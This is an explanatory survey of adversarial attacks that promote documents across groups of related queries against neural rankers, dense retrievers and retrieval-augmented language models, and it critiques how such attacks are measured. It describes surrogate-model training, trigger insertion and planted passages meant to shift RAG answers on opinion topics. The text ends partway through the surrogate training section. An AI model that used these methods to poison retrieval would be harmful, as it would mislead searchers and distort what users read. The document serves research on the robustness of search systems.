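# Attacks that promote one document across a group of related search queries

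## Background: rankers, ranking attacks and groups of queries

A topic attack on a search engine changes one document, or plants a few new ones, so that the attacker's text ranks higher for many queries on the same subject. It is a kind of ranking attack, which means editing a text so that a search system places it higher than its content merits. Most ranking attacks in the research literature target a single query, and the attacker tunes a document to the exact words a user will type. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) widened the target to a query group, a set of queries that represents one topic. The attacker edits one document, called the target document, trying to raise its rank for every query in the group.

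Liu and colleagues give the example of a shoe seller who wants to reach both buyers who search for "shoes for running" and buyers who search for "hiking shoe". A page tuned to one phrase reaches only the people who type it, so the seller would need a separate edit for each phrase, and the edits might interfere with one another. Advertisers on search engines already bid on keywords grouped by topic for the same reason. Liu and colleagues expect that practitioners of black-hat search engine optimisation, who exploit weaknesses in search engines to push pages up the results, will also find topics cheaper to target than single queries.

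Honest publishers also often want a high rank for several queries that represent one topic in their document, which is the starting observation of *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024). The motive need not be financial. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) give the example of someone who spreads misinformation about a public figure and wants to reach everyone who searches for that figure, however they word the search.

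### How a search system orders documents

A search engine has to pick a handful of results from millions of documents in a fraction of a second, and no accurate model is fast enough to examine them all. Engineers therefore split the work into two stages, as the survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes. First-stage retrieval cuts the collection down to a short list of candidates, usually 100 documents in attack experiments. A slower, more accurate model then re-ranks the candidates to produce the order that the user sees.

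The oldest way to run the first stage is to match words. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) explain the basic score, TFIDF, with an example in *Web Spam Taxonomy*. If "apple" makes up 6 of the 30 words on a page, its term frequency is 0.2. If 4 of the 40 documents in the collection contain the word, its inverse document frequency is 10. The page scores 0.2 × 10 = 2 for "apple", and its score for a query is the sum of these products over the words the page and query share. BM25, which supplies the 100 candidates in the topic attack study of Liu and colleagues, belongs to the same family. Word matching is quick, but a page about trainers scores nothing for the query "running shoes" unless it contains at least one of those words.

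A dense retriever gets round this by comparing meanings. It is a neural network that turns any text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and is trained so that a query and a relevant passage receive similar vectors. The score is the dot product of the two, Emb(q) · Emb(p), and the system returns the k passages that score highest. The operator computes the passage vectors once, in advance, so a new query needs one run of the network and one matrix multiplication. A passage has the same vector whatever the query, so an attacker who wants one passage to rank highly across a whole topic must make its vector close to those of many queries.

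A neural ranker, the usual model for the re-ranking stage, takes the query and the document together as one input and produces a single relevance score, f(q, d). In most of the studies the ranker is a version of BERT, a language model trained first on general text and then on the ranking task. Because the network can weigh each word of the query against each word of the document, its scores are more accurate than those from comparing two ready-made vectors. It has to run again for every pair, so engineers use it only on the short list. The document has no fixed position in a vector space, and an edit that raises f for one query may lower it for another.

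The survey sorts attacks by the stage they target. An attack on retrieval brings a new document into the candidate list, while an attack on a neural ranker moves a document already on the list and can't help one that the first stage left out. In the topic experiments of Liu and colleagues, for example, the target documents began at an average rank of 95 to 100 among the 100 candidates. The methods also don't carry over from one stage to the other. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* (2023) reports that attacks built for neural rankers did worse against dense retrievers than simply adding query words to the page.

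### The limit on what the attacker may change

If an attacker could rewrite a page without restriction, the problem would be dull: copying the top result would do. Researchers therefore require the changed document to stay close in meaning to the original. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PRADA*, an attack for one query, state the requirement in a form that later work adopts. The changed document d′ must satisfy

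Rank(q, d′) < Rank(q, d), subject to Sim(d, d′) ≥ ε,

where rank 1 is the top of the list, Sim measures how alike the two texts are, and ε is the least similarity allowed. To compute Sim, a separate network turns both texts into vectors and the attacker takes the cosine of the angle between them. Wu and colleagues also cap the number of words the attacker may change and the number of synonyms on offer for each.

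The limit matters in practice because the shoe seller's page still has to sell shoes, and neither a reader nor a spam filter should detect the edit. A similarity score only approximates these requirements, since an encoder can rate two texts as similar when a person would find one of them odd, so Wu and colleagues also asked human judges.

The two main kinds of edit are word substitution, in which the attacker replaces chosen words with near-synonyms, and trigger attacks, in which the attacker inserts a short string of words, often at the start of the document.

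Attacks on dense retrievers more often add a new passage, which has no original to resemble. Ben-Tov and Sharif instead require the passage to carry the attacker's message. Each of their passages opens with fixed text, and the attack optimises only the trigger that follows. They also limit how many passages the attacker may add.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model itself, including all its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. For each word in the document, the gradient gives a direction in which changing that word's vector would raise the score. The attacker can use these directions to search for a good edit.

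With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and see the results. Wu and colleagues divide black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the relevance score of each result, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the order of the results, and usually only the top part of it. They regard the decision-based case as the realistic one, since public search engines return a ranked list without scores.

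When an attacker can see only the order of the results, most small edits leave the document's rank unchanged, so they don't show which words matter or how to change them. The standard remedy is to train or borrow a surrogate model that stands in for the hidden ranker. The attacker sends the target many ordinary queries, collects the ranked lists it returns, and trains the surrogate to prefer the documents that the target put near the top. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradients to edit the document and submits the finished version to the real engine. The method depends on transfer, meaning that edits that raise the document's rank in the surrogate must also raise it in the target.

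In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) trained a copy of a target ranker using only ranked lists. The copy's top ten results overlapped with the target's by 77.2%. The copy was also almost as good at search, scoring 89.9 to the target's 90.1 on MRR@10, a measure that rewards a ranker for placing the first relevant result near the top. The overlap is more useful to an attacker, because two equally good rankers can still order results differently.

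For topic attacks, Liu and colleagues measured how much the attacker loses by not seeing the target's parameters. They ran their attack once against the unseen target and once with the surrogate itself as the target, which amounts to white-box access. With triggers, on groups of 20 queries, 48.6% of the documents rose for every query in their group in the black-box run and 49.8% in the white-box run. That difference is very small, but the test was an easy one because target and surrogate were both BERT models. A commercial engine may also combine its ranker with signals that can't be inferred from the lists it returns. Wu and colleagues tested a harder case, using a BERT surrogate against two rankers of quite different design, and they report that their single-query attack still worked well.

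The white-box assumption can be realistic for dense retrievers, because an attacker who knows or guesses which public model a system runs can download it. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that seven of the ten best-performing retrievers at the time of their study were open source, and that one small public model had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025.

### From one query to any query

Ranking attacks differ in how many queries one edit must work for. A single-query attack, which the papers also call a paired attack, targets one query and one document. PRADA and PAT, the trigger method of *Order-Disorder*, are both of this type. At the other extreme, a universal attack uses one trigger that should lift any document for any query.

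Wang, Lyu and Anand (2022), in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*, compared two attacks on the same BERT rankers, with white-box access and lists of 100 documents. Their "local" attack chose a few words to maximise one document's score for one query. Their "global" attack chose one set of words to maximise the average score over all the queries. The local attack moved documents further on both collections they tested, which they attributed to the global words being weaker because they had to work across many queries. The global attack still promoted documents by 63 places on average, according to the survey *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022).

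Wang and colleagues also found that about half the words the local attack chose to promote a document came from the query. A universal trigger cannot rely on query words, because queries on unrelated subjects have none in common. A topic attack lies between the two, since queries on one topic usually share vocabulary that it can use.

Two different problems in the middle of the scale go by the same name. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the attacker has every query in the group, and the test uses those same queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif classify attacks by what the attacker knows, and would group this one with single-query attacks, as having a known, finite list of targets. Their own topic case is stricter. The attacker has only a sample of the queries people ask about a concept, and the test uses held-out queries, which are on the same topic but were not used to build the passage.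 A seller who can list twenty likely searches only needs an attack that works on known queries, while one who wants to reach every shoe buyer needs an attack that also works on held-out queries.

Ben-Tov and Sharif found that dense retrievers are harder to attack when the attack targets a broader range of queries. Their attack consistently ranked a planted passage first for a single known query. When the queries concerned one concept, it placed planted passages in the top results for most of them, with those passages making up no more than 0.0001% of the collection, or about nine in a collection of 8.8 million. Broad, unrelated queries were hard to attack and required a much larger share of planted text.

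With a neural ranker, it can be hard to promote one document for several queries even when they all express the same information need. Nachimovsky and colleagues organised contests in which students revised documents to rank well for several such queries. Some contests used a neural ranker and others an older type that combines hand-designed features of the text. The neural ranker's results differed more from one query to the next, and the students found it much harder to rank high for all of them. The students edited by hand, some with the help of text generators, so the result does not carry over directly to an algorithm that uses gradients. It does suggest that a neural ranker may treat queries differently even when they look interchangeable to a person.

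### Term spamming, the ancestor and the baseline

People edited pages to suit search engines long before neural rankers existed. In 2005, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina described term spamming, which means tailoring a page's text, including its title, its address and the words of links that point to it, so that the page seems relevant to some queries. They used the TFIDF score to identify two aims a spammer might have. Repeating a few chosen words gives a page a high score for a specific query. Adding a large number of unrelated words, sometimes a whole dictionary, gives it a small score for many queries, which is enough to surface when a query is rare and few honest pages compete. These two aims roughly match the ends of the scale that Wang and colleagues tested seventeen years later.

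Researchers still use term spamming as a baseline for new attacks. Liu and colleagues adapted it to topics by drawing words at random from the group of queries on a topic and either placing them at the start of the document or replacing a stretch of its text with them. It outperformed the other older methods in their comparison, including several that use gradients, because neural rankers also respond to documents that contain the query's words.

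Its weakness is that it is easy to detect. Liu and colleagues ran a spam detector over the altered documents at four levels of strictness. It flagged between 67.6% and 97.1% of the documents with overwritten text and between 24.7% and 80.2% of those with words added at the start. The detector looks for added query words, so it is better suited to this attack than to subtler ones. Three annotators also judged whether documents had been tampered with. They rated 89% of the originals as untouched, but only 5% of the documents with added words and 4% of those with overwritten text.

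## How a topic is turned into a set of queries

A topic has no clear boundary. Nobody can list every search about shoes, and two people would disagree about which searches to include. Researchers who want to test a topic attack therefore have to build the query group themselves, and their method largely determines how hard the test is.

Liu and colleagues built two sets of query groups, one from the subtopics of a search evaluation contest and one from a log of real searches. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses two sets. It attacks retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question from documents that a retriever has fetched. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another attack on RAG, spreads its queries over whole networks of related subjects. The student contests of Nachimovsky and colleagues use the narrowest groups,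 each made up of several wordings of one information need.

| Study | Source of the queries | Groups | Queries per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nachimovsky and colleagues | Published wordings of one information need | 30 | 3 |
| Liu and colleagues, ClueWeb09 | Subtopics from the TREC 2012 contest | 50 | 5.84 on average |
| Liu and colleagues, MS MARCO | One seed query and 19 neighbours from the ORCAS click log | 200 | 20 |
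| Gong and colleagues, *Topic-FlipRAG*, MS MARCO | Clusters of similar queries, filtered for diversity | 29 | 22.28 on average |
| Gong and colleagues, *Topic-FlipRAG*, PROCON | Questions by a language model | More than 80 | 40 before filtering |
| Gong and colleagues, *DiscourseFlip* | Questions by a language model on a network of subjects | 40 | 146 on average |

### How researchers built the groups

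The three queries in each student contest came from UQV, a public test collection that gives a short backstory for each information need and many ways of phrasing it as a search. One was the main query for the backstory. To pick the other two, Nachimovsky and colleagues dropped the variants that did badly at retrieving relevant documents, then repeatedly added the variant least similar to those already chosen, judging similarity by shared words and by how alike the search results were. The three queries therefore ask for the same thing but differ more than three picked at random would.

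Liu and colleagues took their smaller groups from the 2012 web contest at TREC, a series of contests in which research teams run their search systems on shared data. The organisers chose 50 queries and gave each a set of subtopics, one for each thing a searcher might want. Liu and colleagues treated the subtopics of one query as a group of related queries and ran their attack on ClueWeb09-B, a collection of 50 million web documents. These related queries average 7.93 words, against 4.72 in their other dataset.

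The other dataset starts from MS MARCO, a public collection of search queries and 3.2 million documents. The 5,193 queries available for the attack included too few on any one subject, so Liu and colleagues added queries from ORCAS, a log of more than 10 million distinct queries with the MS MARCO documents that people clicked on. They picked 200 MS MARCO queries at random as seeds. Using Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, they found the 100 logged queries closest to each seed by cosine similarity. They drew 19 of the 100 at random for variety and added the seed to make a group of 20. One seed was a question about whether the Nizuc resort is all-inclusive. Liu and colleagues sum up its group as "all inclusive resorts", a much broader topic than the seed.

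*Topic-FlipRAG*, by Gong and colleagues, also uses MS MARCO, but without seeds. It groups the queries with K-means, which sorts items into a fixed number of clusters by assigning each item to the nearest cluster centre, moving each centre to the average of its members, and repeating until the clusters settle. The researchers kept only the 29 clusters that had enough queries and enough variety among them. The average similarity between queries in a cluster is about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical.

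Gong and colleagues' second dataset covers controversial questions from PROCON.ORG, a website that sets out arguments for and against each one. They asked the language model GPT-4o to act as a user and write 40 queries for each question. For the question of whether binge-watching is good for you, one query is about whether it is addictive or relaxing, and another is about opinions on binge-watching trends. They then removed near-duplicates, keeping queries with a similarity below about 0.85. The remaining queries have an average similarity of about 0.7, but they don't report how many there were per topic.

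For *DiscourseFlip*, Gong and colleagues took 40 root topics from PROCON.ORG and Wikipedia's list of most-revised pages, then had GPT-5-mini expand each one into a tree of related entities, events and issues. They discarded any node that matched no Wikipedia entry and pruned branches that repeated one another. For each remaining node, a model wrote three short opinion questions, and the researchers picked one at random. This gave 5,843 queries, with an average of 104 per topic in sport and 197 in politics.

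### Size, spread and authorship

Group size matters most when the attacker wants to succeed on every query in the group. If a changed document had an independent 95% chance of rising for each query, it would rise for every query 74% of the time in a group of six and 36% of the time in a group of 20. Queries on one topic resemble one another, so the real chances are linked and the drop should be smaller. Still, Liu and colleagues say group size is why attacks lifted documents for a whole group more often on ClueWeb09 than on MS MARCO. The two datasets also differ in the length of their queries and documents and in the data used to train the ranker, so size may not be the only reason.

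One document is not enough for 146 queries, so *DiscourseFlip* lets the attacker plant up to ten for each root topic, or about one for every 15 queries. Each document therefore has to cover slightly fewer queries than the single document in Liu and colleagues' MS MARCO groups, but its queries are much less similar to one another.

Spread is harder to compare, because only *Topic-FlipRAG* reports a figure for it. The paper doesn't name the model that produced its similarity scores, and a score of 0.5 from one model can mean the same closeness as 0.7 from another. If a single model scored both of the paper's datasets, the MS MARCO clusters are looser than the PROCON sets. K-means puts every query into some cluster, including queries that fit nowhere, so a cluster with low average similarity may cover one broad subject or contain unrelated queries. A filter that keeps the most diverse clusters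 will keep both kinds.

The nearest-neighbour method is weak in a different way because it takes the 100 closest queries without requiring them to be close to the seed. For a subject that people search for constantly, a log of 10 million queries may contain hundreds of near-copies of the seed, so the queries in the group will be very similar. For a rare subject, the hundredth neighbour may be about something else. Liu and colleagues publish no similarity figures, so readers can't tell how similar the queries in each of the 200 groups are.

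The PROCON queries may be less like real searches than the ORCAS queries, which people typed. GPT-4o wrote the PROCON queries by guessing what people would type, and Gong and colleagues don't compare them with a search log. Their main points may also be easier to extract than those of real searches, because the attack starts by having a language model list the main points of the queries, and that model can be a close relative of GPT-4o, such as GPT-4o-mini.

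The rules for writing the *DiscourseFlip* queries probably make the test easier too. Each query must name its node and be at most 12 words long, so any planted document that names a node is certain to share words with the query that tests it. People who use a search engine often leave the name out, misspell it or use a nickname.

### Where the idea of a topic comes under strain

Different wordings of one need clearly belong in the same group, and a document that answers one of them answers them all. Yet the student contests showed that a neural ranker can rank documents differently for each wording. Nachimovsky and colleagues looked at every document that came first for at least one of the three queries. With the older, feature-based ranker, about two thirds of these documents came first for all three. With the neural ranker, fewer than 9% did, and more than 60% came first for only one.

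Nachimovsky and colleagues chose wordings that differed from one another, so these figures may exaggerate how much ordinary paraphrases diverge. But both rankers were tested on the same queries, so the choice of wordings alone can't explain the gap between the rankers.

Facets of one subject are separate needs that a single page could meet. In Gong and colleagues' example of wearable technology, one person asks about a smartwatch's battery life and another about the accuracy of its health tracking. An honest smartwatch review could answer both. The two queries share hardly any words, so the attacker can't reach both with one phrase. The TREC subtopics test this case directly, because the organisers divided each subject by what searchers need. Similarity is a less reliable way to find facets. The nearest neighbours of a query about smartwatch batteries may well be queries about phone batteries,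 and the group would then be about batteries instead of watches.

The *DiscourseFlip* networks also contain subjects that are relevant to each other but not similar. In an example from Gong and colleagues, an attacker who wants to shape opinion on whether there is an AI bubble in the stock market targets queries about Microsoft stock, return on investment and the dot-com bubble. A method based on similarity would be unlikely to group these queries, and someone who looks up Microsoft stock may not be thinking about a bubble. The queries are connected by the conclusion the attacker wants people to draw. Gong and colleagues chose such queries deliberately, because a safeguard that covers only the root topic may miss them.

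This is a very loose use of the word "topic". The shoe seller's topic is something the searchers have in common, but here the attacker decides what belongs to the topic. The share of queries that an attack affects in such a network therefore can't be compared directly with the share it affects in a group of 20 similar searches.

The way researchers divide queries can also bias a comparison between attacks. To use the earlier *Topic-FlipRAG* attack as a baseline on these networks, Gong and colleagues split each network's nodes at random into as many sets as there were documents to plant, and treated each set as a topic. *Topic-FlipRAG* works by finding what the queries in a set have in common, and randomly grouped queries have less in common than queries on a real topic. The baseline may well have done better on sets of related nodes.

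### Queries the attacker has already seen

In all six constructions the attacker knows the test queries in advance. The students saw their three queries before they wrote anything. *Topic-FlipRAG* uses the full query list in both stages, and Gong and colleagues describe no held-out queries. *DiscourseFlip* tries out each draft on the same questions later used to measure its success, though on substitute models. Good scores in these tests are therefore weaker evidence than success on held-out queries, which Ben-Tov and Sharif used.

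Liu and colleagues test on the same documents and queries they used for training. They train a small network to choose the edits, stop updating it, and then run it over the full dataset to get the scores they report. They argue that this is reasonable because the attacker's environment is explicit, and they cite a study of programs that play Atari games, where researchers often score a program on the game it trained on.

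That argument works for an attacker with a fixed list of queries, who can train again for the next list. But the experiment doesn't show whether a changed document would also rise for a twenty-first query on the same subject, or whether the trained network could edit new documents or handle a new group without further training. Liu and colleagues leave new groups and new documents to future work.

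They already had new queries to test on, since they found 100 neighbours for each seed and used 19, leaving 81 spare in each group. *DiscourseFlip* likewise had two unused questions for each node. Testing on these spare queries would have taken little extra work, though it would have been an easy test because they probably resemble the queries the attacker saw.

### The choice of target document

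How hard a query group is to attack depends on which document the attacker has to promote. For each group, Liu and colleagues chose ten documents at random from the bottom of the candidate list, with an average rank of 95 to 100. Over 20 queries, such a document can rank in the top half for at most two. In the resort group, one target was the page of another resort hotel, with an average rank of 98.5. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they counted a document missing from the list for some queries, which is likely when the queries differ.

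Starting near the bottom of the ranking makes some results look better and others worse. The document can rise more than 90 places, and those just above it are probably weak matches too, so even a modest edit may move it up a little for every query. But reaching the top ten is much harder from rank 98 than from rank 15. A seller's own page would often start higher than these targets because it is at least about the product.

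For its MS MARCO clusters, *Topic-FlipRAG* uses even lower-ranked targets. From the 1,000 passages most relevant to each topic, Gong and colleagues chose the one with the worst average rank. This gives one target per topic, or 29 in total, compared with 2,000 group-document pairs in Liu and colleagues' MS MARCO test. A passage near rank 1,000 can climb several hundred places without affecting what a user reads, because the language model in Gong and colleagues' RAG system sees only the top three documents.

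For the PROCON questions, Gong and colleagues ranked the documents on the side they wanted to promote by relevance and attacked the five least relevant. They also ran the attack on the five most relevant for comparison. Before the attack, documents on the chosen side held 42.6% of the top three places. The attack raised this to 70.2% with the least relevant documents and to 79.2% with the most relevant. Gong and colleagues point out that a real attacker might well choose the most relevant documents, so their main results may understate the danger.

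In *DiscourseFlip*, the attacker's documents are new to the collection and have no starting rank, so the difficulty of the attack depends on the text they compete with. Gong and colleagues built the collection by fetching the top 100 web passages for each query and cutting them into chunks, which produced 314,477 chunks for politics and 78,873 for sport. They consider politics harder to attack because it has more competing text and its networks have more nodes to cover.

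## How success is measured across a group of queries

An attack on a single query is easy to score because the document either rises in the ranking or doesn't. An attack on twenty queries usually raises the document for some of them and by different amounts, so researchers have to decide how many queries it must rise for, and by how much, to count as a success.

### Success at a level

Liu and colleagues answer the first question with a threshold. Take a target document d, its changed version d′ and a query group Q. The attack succeeds at level α, a number between 0 and 1, if some subset Qα of the group satisfies

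|Qα| / |Q| ≥ α, and Rank(q, d′) < Rank(q, d) for every q in Qα,

subject to Sim(d, d′) ≥ ε. The rank condition and the similarity floor are the same as in the single-query definition of Wu and colleagues, and only the subset is new. The similarity condition doesn't involve the queries at all, so the attacker has one allowance of edits for the whole group, whether it holds five queries or fifty.

The group success rate, QSR@a, is the percentage of attacked documents that rise for at least a% of the queries in their group. Liu and colleagues report it for a = 50, 75 and 100. A document that passes at 100 also passes at 75 and 50, so the score never increases as the threshold rises. The required number of queries is rounded up, which can make the threshold stricter in small groups. To pass at 75%, a document must rise for 15 queries in a group of 20, but for five in a group of six, which is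 83%. In a group of three, QSR@75 and QSR@100 both require a rise for all three queries.

The definition includes the similarity floor, but QSR@a doesn't, and Liu and colleagues give no value for ε in their experiments. They instead limit edits to at most five trigger words or 50 substituted words, use a training reward that favours natural text, and score naturalness separately. When they dropped the naturalness terms from the reward, QSR@100 for triggers on MS MARCO rose from 48.6% to 55.8%, but annotators found the edits much easier to spot. Ranking the two versions by QSR@100 alone would therefore favour the one with more noticeable edits.

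Liu and colleagues add two measures of how far a document moves. Average boost is the mean number of places gained, over documents and queries. The top-K rate, reported for K = 10 and K = 5, is the percentage of documents that the attack lifts into the first K places. Their wording, "promoted into top-K to each query in a group", could mean that they average over the queries or that they require a top-K place for all of them. A document that reaches the top ten for one query in five would score 20% on the first reading and zero on the second. The first reading is the natural extension of the single-query measure in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024), the percentage of documents that reach the top K for their one target query.

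### Two documents compared

Suppose a group has five queries, and two target documents each start at ranks 95, 96, 97, 98 and 99. The attack moves document A to ranks 5, 20, 90, 94 and 99, and document B up one place for every query.

| Measure | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries for which it rises | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Success at 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Success at 75% | Yes | Yes |
| Success at 100% | No | Yes |
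| Average boost | 35.4 places | 1 place |
| Queries with a top-ten place | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

B beats A on QSR@100, the strictest success rate, because a gain of one place counts as much as a gain of 90. Yet B never gets above rank 94, where no ordinary searcher would see it. This convention comes from single-query research and is still in use. *Led to Mislead* (2026) and *One Word is Enough* (2026) both count any rise as a success. The convention is more misleading for groups of queries, because QSR@100 sounds like the most demanding measure, but an attack can score well on it with tiny gains on every query.

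Average boost has the opposite fault. Document A gained 90, 76, 7, 4 and 0 places, so two queries supplied 166 of the 177 places gained. The average of 35.4 doesn't show that the attack did nothing for one query and almost nothing for two others. A third document that rose by 35 or 36 places for every query would have about the same average, but it would rank near 60 for all of them.

The average also weights every place equally, so a move from 95 to 85 counts the same as a move from 11 to 1. *One Word is Enough* partly addresses this by reporting success separately for each band of ten starting ranks. It leaves out documents already in the top ten, which have little room to rise. Liu and colleagues' targets all have average starting ranks within one such band, so their scores don't show how well the attack would work on a page starting at rank 30.

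Of the measures in the table, the top-ten rate is the closest to what a seller wants. *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (2024), a study of attacks that ignore the query, gives the usual reason for a cutoff at ten: users mostly interact with the first ten results. QSR and average boost don't show whether anyone sees the page.

*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), on attacks against language models that make recommendations from web pages, distinguishes Success@k, which counts any target in the top k after the attack, from Promote@k, which counts only targets that started outside the top k. The difference hardly matters for documents that begin near rank 98, but it would matter if an attacker chose pages that already ranked well, as Gong and colleagues did in one of their comparison runs.

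### Whether the language model reads the document

In a RAG system the user sees an answer instead of a ranking, so the attacker's document has to be among the few passed to the language model and then change its answer. Gong and colleagues measure these two steps separately.

For the first step, *Topic-FlipRAG* and *DiscourseFlip*, both by Gong and colleagues, report a ranking attack success rate (RASR) but define it differently. *Topic-FlipRAG* defines it as how often a target document rises in a query's ranking, which gives document A 80% and document B 100%. *DiscourseFlip* defines it as the percentage of queries for which at least one attack document appears in the top K results, with K set to 5, which gives A 20% and B zero.

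The second definition suits planted documents, which have no earlier rank to rise from. It also gives the attacker more chances, because any one of up to ten documents can succeed for a query, whereas the first averages over every document and query. The two papers' figures are therefore not directly comparable. *Topic-FlipRAG* reports a RASR of 51.9% for its attack on the retriever Contriever when promoting opposing documents. The same attack scores 24.06% as a baseline in *DiscourseFlip*. The retriever and queries also differ, so the lower score doesn't show that the attack became weaker.

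The first kind of RASR is closer to the group success rate, but it has no threshold. The three QSR figures give lower and upper bounds on this RASR. In a group of 20, a document that passes at 75% but fails at 100% rose for 15 to 19 queries. With triggers on MS MARCO, Liu and colleagues report 100%, 93.4% and 48.6% at the three levels, so their documents rose in 86% to 96% of all document-query pairs.

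An attack can raise its target documents in most cases and still leave them far below the top three results, which the model reads. *Topic-FlipRAG* also reports the share of targets that reach the top 50 and the top 500 on MS MARCO. Its attack raised documents 99.29% of the time and brought 18.35% of them into the top 50.

The choice of measure can change which of two attacks looks more successful. In the same test, a gradient-based method called Collision had a RASR of 93.19%, compared with 64.39% for a baseline that puts one query from the group at the start of the document. But the baseline brought 2.94% of its documents into the top 50, compared with 0.46% for Collision.

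Gong and colleagues also report boost rank, the counterpart of average boost, and count a fall in rank as a negative gain. *FlippedRAG* (2025), the single-query forerunner of *Topic-FlipRAG*, defines boost rank as the average of the total gain for all target documents under each query. By that wording, three documents that each gain 20 places would together score 60, and the score grows with the number of documents the attacker changes.

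Top3-v is the measure closest to what the model reads. It is the share of the top three places held by documents on the attacker's side after the attack, minus the share before, so it runs from −1 to 1. If one of the three documents supported the attacker's view before and two do afterwards, top3-v is 0.33. It counts every document on that side, whoever wrote it, so it is zero when the attacker's document replaces an honest one that takes the same position. This is reasonable because the balance of views in what the model reads hasn't changed.

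### Whether the answer changes

Gong and colleagues use a separate language model to label each answer 0 (opposing), 1 (neutral) or 2 (supporting). Average stance variation (ASV) is the mean change in this score. *FlippedRAG* and *DiscourseFlip* measure change towards the attacker's target, so change in the other direction should lower ASV, while *Topic-FlipRAG* uses the absolute difference.

Suppose an attacker wants two neutral answers to become supporting, but one becomes supporting and the other opposing. The directional ASV is then 0 and the absolute ASV is 1. *FlippedRAG* reports that some attacks did move the answer away from the target.

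The absolute version also picks up random variation. In *Topic-FlipRAG* the language model runs at a temperature of 1.0, so its choice of words is partly random, and the average ASV is about 0.24 even with no attack. Gong and colleagues subtract this baseline to get an adjusted figure, Δ-ASV. The subtraction is sensible, but Δ-ASV still doesn't show the direction of the change. An attack that only made answers more erratic, moving as many away from the target as towards it, would still have a positive Δ-ASV. In their binge-watching example, answers do gather on the side the attacker chose, so for that topic at least the shift was in the intended direction.

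*DiscourseFlip* reports ASV as a percentage but doesn't specify whether 100% means one step on the scale or the full two steps, so its values can't be compared with the 0-to-2 figures.

*DiscourseFlip* adds node coverage, the fraction of nodes in its network of related subjects whose score moves towards the target. Coverage can't reach 100% if the system's answers on some nodes already match the target before the attack, because those scores can't move any closer.

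Gong and colleagues formally define a node as covered only if the planted document is retrieved and the answer takes the target stance, but the coverage they report counts any answer that takes the target stance, even if the planted document wasn't retrieved. In one of their weakest baselines, attack documents reached the top five for 0.80% of queries, while coverage was 4.48%. At least 3.68% of the nodes must therefore have counted as covered for some other reason, such as noise in the answers or labels. The paper doesn't subtract a no-attack baseline, so coverage of about 5% may mean that the attack did nothing.

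The last measure, the Discourse Leverage Index or DLI, relates coverage to the number of documents planted. Let r be the number of nodes whose answers moved, divided by the number of documents injected. Then

DLI = max(0, 1 − e^(1−r)) × 100%.

An attack that moves one node per document or fewer has a DLI of zero. The DLI is 63% at two nodes per document, 86% at three and 98% at five. In one *DiscourseFlip* test, coverage was 27.09% of an average of 146 nodes, or about 39.6 nodes. The attack used ten documents, so r, the number of nodes moved per document, was about 3.96. This gives a DLI of 94.8%, which matches the published value.

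The DLI curve flattens so quickly that the index barely distinguishes between strong attacks. Going from five nodes per document to ten doubles the effect but adds less than two percentage points to the DLI. The index also depends on network size. With ten documents, 20% coverage gives a DLI of about 66% on an average sports topic, which has 104 nodes, and about 95% on an average political topic, which has 197. Coverage is therefore safer for comparing subjects.

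The formula is useful for checking the published numbers, though. In the test where the attacker wants opposition, the main results of *DiscourseFlip* list the *Topic-FlipRAG* baseline at 12.77% coverage and a DLI of 85.91%. Under the formula, 12.77% coverage would give a DLI of only about 58%. The paper's breakdown by subject lists the same baseline at 20.26% coverage, which does give 85.9%. The 12.77% figure is probably a mistake, and it makes the baseline look weaker than it was.

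### What the measures leave out

All of these measures count every query equally, however many people type it. Document A reaches the top ten for one of five queries, so its unweighted top-ten rate is 20% whether that query accounts for 60% of searches on the topic or 2%. In the first case, most people who search for the topic will find A on the first page, while in the second almost nobody will.

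A better measure would weight each query by how often people ask it. A seller or a propagandist would surely care more about that measure than about QSR@100, which counts the whole group as a failure if the attack fails on one rare query. But nobody knows how often people ask the queries that a language model wrote, such as those for the PROCON topics and *DiscourseFlip*.

No measure combines rank with concealment. Liu and colleagues test the two separately, and separate averages don't show how many documents both rise in rank and escape detection. If 60% of documents rise in rank for the whole group of queries and a detector misses 60%, the share that do both could be from 20% to 60%.

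The measures also mostly leave out the attacker's effort. DLI counts planted documents but leaves out their length and the number of trial queries the attacker sends. *SIREN* reports what fraction of attacks reach first place within 1, 5, 10 and 20 attempts. A study of a topic attack could report group success in the same way, against the number of queries sent to the target engine.

The group measures show how well an attack worked for the attacker, but not how it affected search quality, which a search company would want to know. The study of query-independent attacks also measured how search quality changes when only relevant documents carry the attack, and when only irrelevant ones do. Two topic attacks can have identical QSR, average boost and top-ten rate even if one lifts a useful page and the other a useless page, but only the second makes the results worse for searchers.

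## A reinforcement-learning attack on a black-box ranker

Liu and colleagues' topic attack, RELEVANT, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns to favour those that bring higher rewards. Here the program edits a document one word at a time. The attacker can't get scores from the hidden ranker, so the program trains against a surrogate model that supplies the rewards.

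Liu and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because they see an attack as a repeated exchange, in which a page's owner edits it, the engine ranks it again, and the owner uses the new position to guide further edits. A program that learns from rewards can also keep learning when the engine changes, but the target ranker stays fixed in the main experiment.

### Training the surrogate

RELEVANT trains its surrogate on the target's ranked lists of 100 documents. It labels the documents by position, treating the first k as relevant and the others as irrelevant. Liu and colleagues set k to 1 for MS MARCO and 20 for ClueWeb09, which has more relevant documents per query. The surrogate starts as an ordinary BERT model and learns by minimising a hinge loss, averaged over the queries:

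loss = max(0, η − f̃(q, d⁺) + f̃(q, d⁻))

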